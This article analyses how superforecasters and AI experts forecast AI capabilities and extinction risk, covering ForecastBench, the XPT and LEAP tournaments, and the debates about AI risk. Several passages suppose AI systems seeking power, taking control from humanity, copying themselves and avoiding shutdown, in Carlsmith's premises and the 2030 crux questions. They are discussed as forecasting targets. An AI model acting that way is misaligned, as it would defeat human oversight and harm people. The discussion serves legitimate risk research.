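FRI also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. They still expected slightly less impact, even though they now expected new capabilities sooner than experts did.

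Even their earlier dates may be too late. If METR's 80% time horizon grows from about three hours in May 2026 to the six hours Todd forecasts for December, it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027 at the same pace.

### ForecastBench and the 2024 baseline

LEAP participants also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters' median was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. FRI called the superforecasters the most bullish group, but Good Judgment objected that many of them also thought an AI victory would mean little. One wrote that, with so many systems entering, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

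In spring 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems on ForecastBench, which includes market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and dataset questions, generated from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

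The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for the system's overall score, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would arise 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. Superforecasters had predicted that AI would beat them in 2028. Parity falls short of that, but reaching it this early suggests that their date was too late.

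Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that superforecasters had not taken part since 2024. FRI had collected their forecasts only once, in July of that year, from people working largely alone. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI compares the two by adjusting scores for question difficulty, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Research from the Good Judgment Project supports the company's point that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment Inc sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but FRI also lists the age of the human baseline as a caveat.

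Good Judgment's other complaint was that AI systems may just copy market prices. FRI had found that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the scores of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters as of 11 August. On market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after an adjustment for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. The market questions therefore provide little evidence that either adds much to the price.

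FRI promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December. Good Judgment has already said that forecasts from another one-off round would go out of date too. It wants an ongoing contest in which superforecasters can discuss and revise their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

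## Why were their forecasts too low, and does that discredit their views on AI risk?

Many superforecasters at first mistook rapid AI progress for another round of hype, and even forecasters who thought the progress was real often extrapolated from trends that proved too slow. These errors are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to dismiss their low estimates of AI risk, because much of the disagreement about risk is over what would happen after very capable AI exists.

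### Hype, base rates and knowledge of AI

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, wrote that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because someone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of overpromising, with the breakthrough always about 30 years away. According to Hadshar, XPT teams also cited the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI as a reason to expect slow progress.

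A habit of discounting technological promises would explain why superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on both AI and climate technology, although it made them more accurate only on climate. This explanation fits their spring 2026 forecasts less well, since they then expected some AI capabilities sooner than experts did. By that time, they could use several years of rapid AI progress as a base rate.

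McCluskey also thought that many superforecasters knew too little about AI. One participant found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the participant then accepted that the problem might be solvable. Participants had little time for more conversations like this, because the organisers encouraged them to divide their attention among at least 15 questions.

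McCluskey was arguing for one side, but the forecasts of AI spending support him. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected $65 million. FRI's research director said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he expected both figures to be too low and the superforecasters' to be further off.

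Still, lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the XPT's experts and many AI researchers also expected too little progress.

### Extrapolating the wrong trend

Todd's forecasts for LEAP were higher than most but still too low, and he has examined why. In early 2025, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and he couldn't tell whether this would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it produces forecasts that are too low if the faster trend continues. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

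His other mistake was to think in percentage points. He writes that on a benchmark where scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can't double forever, so it makes more sense to track the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one.

On FrontierMath, extrapolating the odds of a correct answer would have given a much closer forecast than extrapolating the score in a straight line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score rose from 2% around the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which means the odds grew about 34-fold. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 90% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A straight line through the same two scores gives only 70%.

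However, OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score from 2% to 24% around the start of the year. From a starting score of 24%, the same calculation gives about 55% for September 2026. A forecaster who understood exponential growth could therefore still have been far too low if they took 2% as the typical score. Todd was describing his own mistakes, so it is only a guess that superforecasters made them too.

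### The choice of questions

The choice of questions can also make forecasters look too pessimistic about AI progress. Researchers often build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, which leaves scores a lot of room to rise.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined forecasts commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. Metaculus's forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

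The XPT's four AI results all measured performance on tests, so a broader set of questions might have made superforecasters look better. But Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards. Since then, superforecasters have also underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which the choice of benchmarks can't explain.

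### How much do four misses prove?

If each group counts as a single forecaster and the four XPT results are independent, the results favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. The calculation multiplies the probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

- Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020
- Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

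Dividing the first product by the second gives about 65, so someone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand would now be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI progress.

But the results were not independent, because better language models improved all four. If they were one surprise, they should count only once. Each result alone favours the experts by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1, so one surprise would favour them by about 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then be 75% sure of the experts, while someone who had trusted superforecasters three times as much, because of their record in politics, would now trust both equally.

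The right figure is between 3 and 65, and probably nearer to 3. Even 3 may favor the experts too much. FRI's probabilities seem to be for scores at or above the actual one, so a forecaster who predicted perfect scores on every test would look best. A fairer calculation would use the probability that each group gave to scores close to the result.

### Which groups did better?

One group came close on most benchmarks in 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the start of the year to predict where AI would be by the end of it. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

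| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
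| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of these forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Even this group forecast only about half the revenue that AI companies reached.

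The survey's results can't be compared directly with those of superforecasters, who answered different questions, often over longer periods. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so the survey doesn't show that expecting it soon makes people better forecasters.

Todd also rates company leaders' predictions well. He says that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* described the course its authors thought most likely, but their median forecast was slower, so some delay was consistent with their views.

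Winners are easy to find after the fact. If 421 people guessed at random on seven yes-or-no questions, about three would get all seven right. Likewise, groups that always expect fast change will look best after a period of fast change. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so their recent accuracy is poor evidence that they would predict a slowdown. To earn more trust, these groups would have to do well again on questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

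### Estimates of AI risk in the XPT

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports these median estimates of the risk from AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
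| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 3% comes from 29 AI experts, who were only part of the tournament's expert group. Hadshar counts 88 superforecasters on these questions, which suggests that the XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and that the accounts giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts are wrong.

Superforecasters rated AI the most likely cause of human extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear war. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The two groups also agreed almost exactly on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not just more worried about everything. Karger thinks the groups agreed on natural risks because there is historical evidence about them.

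Estimates this small can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When FRI asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. FRI staff expected the effect to be smaller among superforecasters and experts, but had not measured it.

Among both superforecasters and experts, those who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. These results are weak evidence that the superforecasters' own estimates were right.

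### Why debate did not close the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. The discussion may have been too shallow. One participant later wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in his part of the tournament.

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. FRI chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups was larger than in the XPT. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

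The two groups still disagreed. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Several concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after GPT-4's release, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

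Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about how soon such systems would become far more capable than people, whether the systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

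The two groups' answers reflected different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals often died out when humans arrived on a continent.

Participants also looked for questions that would settle by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Karger has said that the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

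### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment Inc's superforecasters considered the risk one step at a time. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had written a report that divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Superforecasters first reviewed it alone, then discussed it on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their answers with his own:

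| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
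| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters expected more from AI than Carlsmith did and thought it would be harder to make safe. Their overall risk estimate was lower because they doubted that unsafe systems would do enormous damage or take control. Even if the first three premises were certain, the risk would be only 0.5% based on their other answers, compared with about 25% based on Carlsmith's.

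When superforecasters estimated the whole risk directly, they said 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. People who multiply many steps may forget to raise their later estimates to account for the earlier premises being true, which makes the product too low. The last premise is also partly a moral judgment, as Carlsmith notes, and forecasting skill may not help much with it. Without that premise, Carlsmith's product is about 5.4% and the superforecasters' is about 0.5%, still a tenfold difference.

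Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but did not change it much. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their forecasts over such a long period.

### Does underestimating capabilities mean underestimating risk?

The argument that the low forecasts discredit superforecasters' views on AI risk is that more capable AI could do more damage, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. If superforecasters expect powerful AI too late, they will also underestimate the danger this century.

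LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 supports the link between faster AI progress and greater danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who becomes more confident of rapid progress should therefore become more worried, though not always by much. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the risk from 3.6% to 6.8%.

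XPT superforecasters made the same connection. Those who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%. The superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. If one person held the superforecasters' median views, raising their chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 90% would raise their estimate of extinction risk to about 0.9%. That is four times the original estimate, but less than half of the experts' 2%. When both groups assume that AGI will arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate is still six times as high.

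So better forecasts of capabilities would have raised superforecasters' estimates, but not to the level of the experts'. The rest of the gap depends on premises like the last three in Carlsmith's argument, which benchmark scores provide little evidence about. The two groups in the XPT also disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its abilities. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

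FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy in the XPT and estimates of long-run risk. This finding supports neither side, though people sometimes cite it to defend the superforecasters. The accuracy scores combined AI with climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so they could easily hide a link between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk. Karger made a more direct comparison between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. The two groups' short-run forecasts were very similar, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right about the risk.

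A better reason to suspect that the capability errors carry over is the assumption, made by the skeptics in FRI's 2023 project, that the world changes slowly. This assumption mattered a good deal to their estimates of risk, and it may also have made superforecasters too cautious about benchmarks. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. If the changes the skeptics expected over centuries came within decades, much of that 30% risk could come before 2100. So far, though, AI's effects on GDP and employment have been about as small as superforecasters expected.

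Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts about less extreme harm. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62%, and the public 35%.
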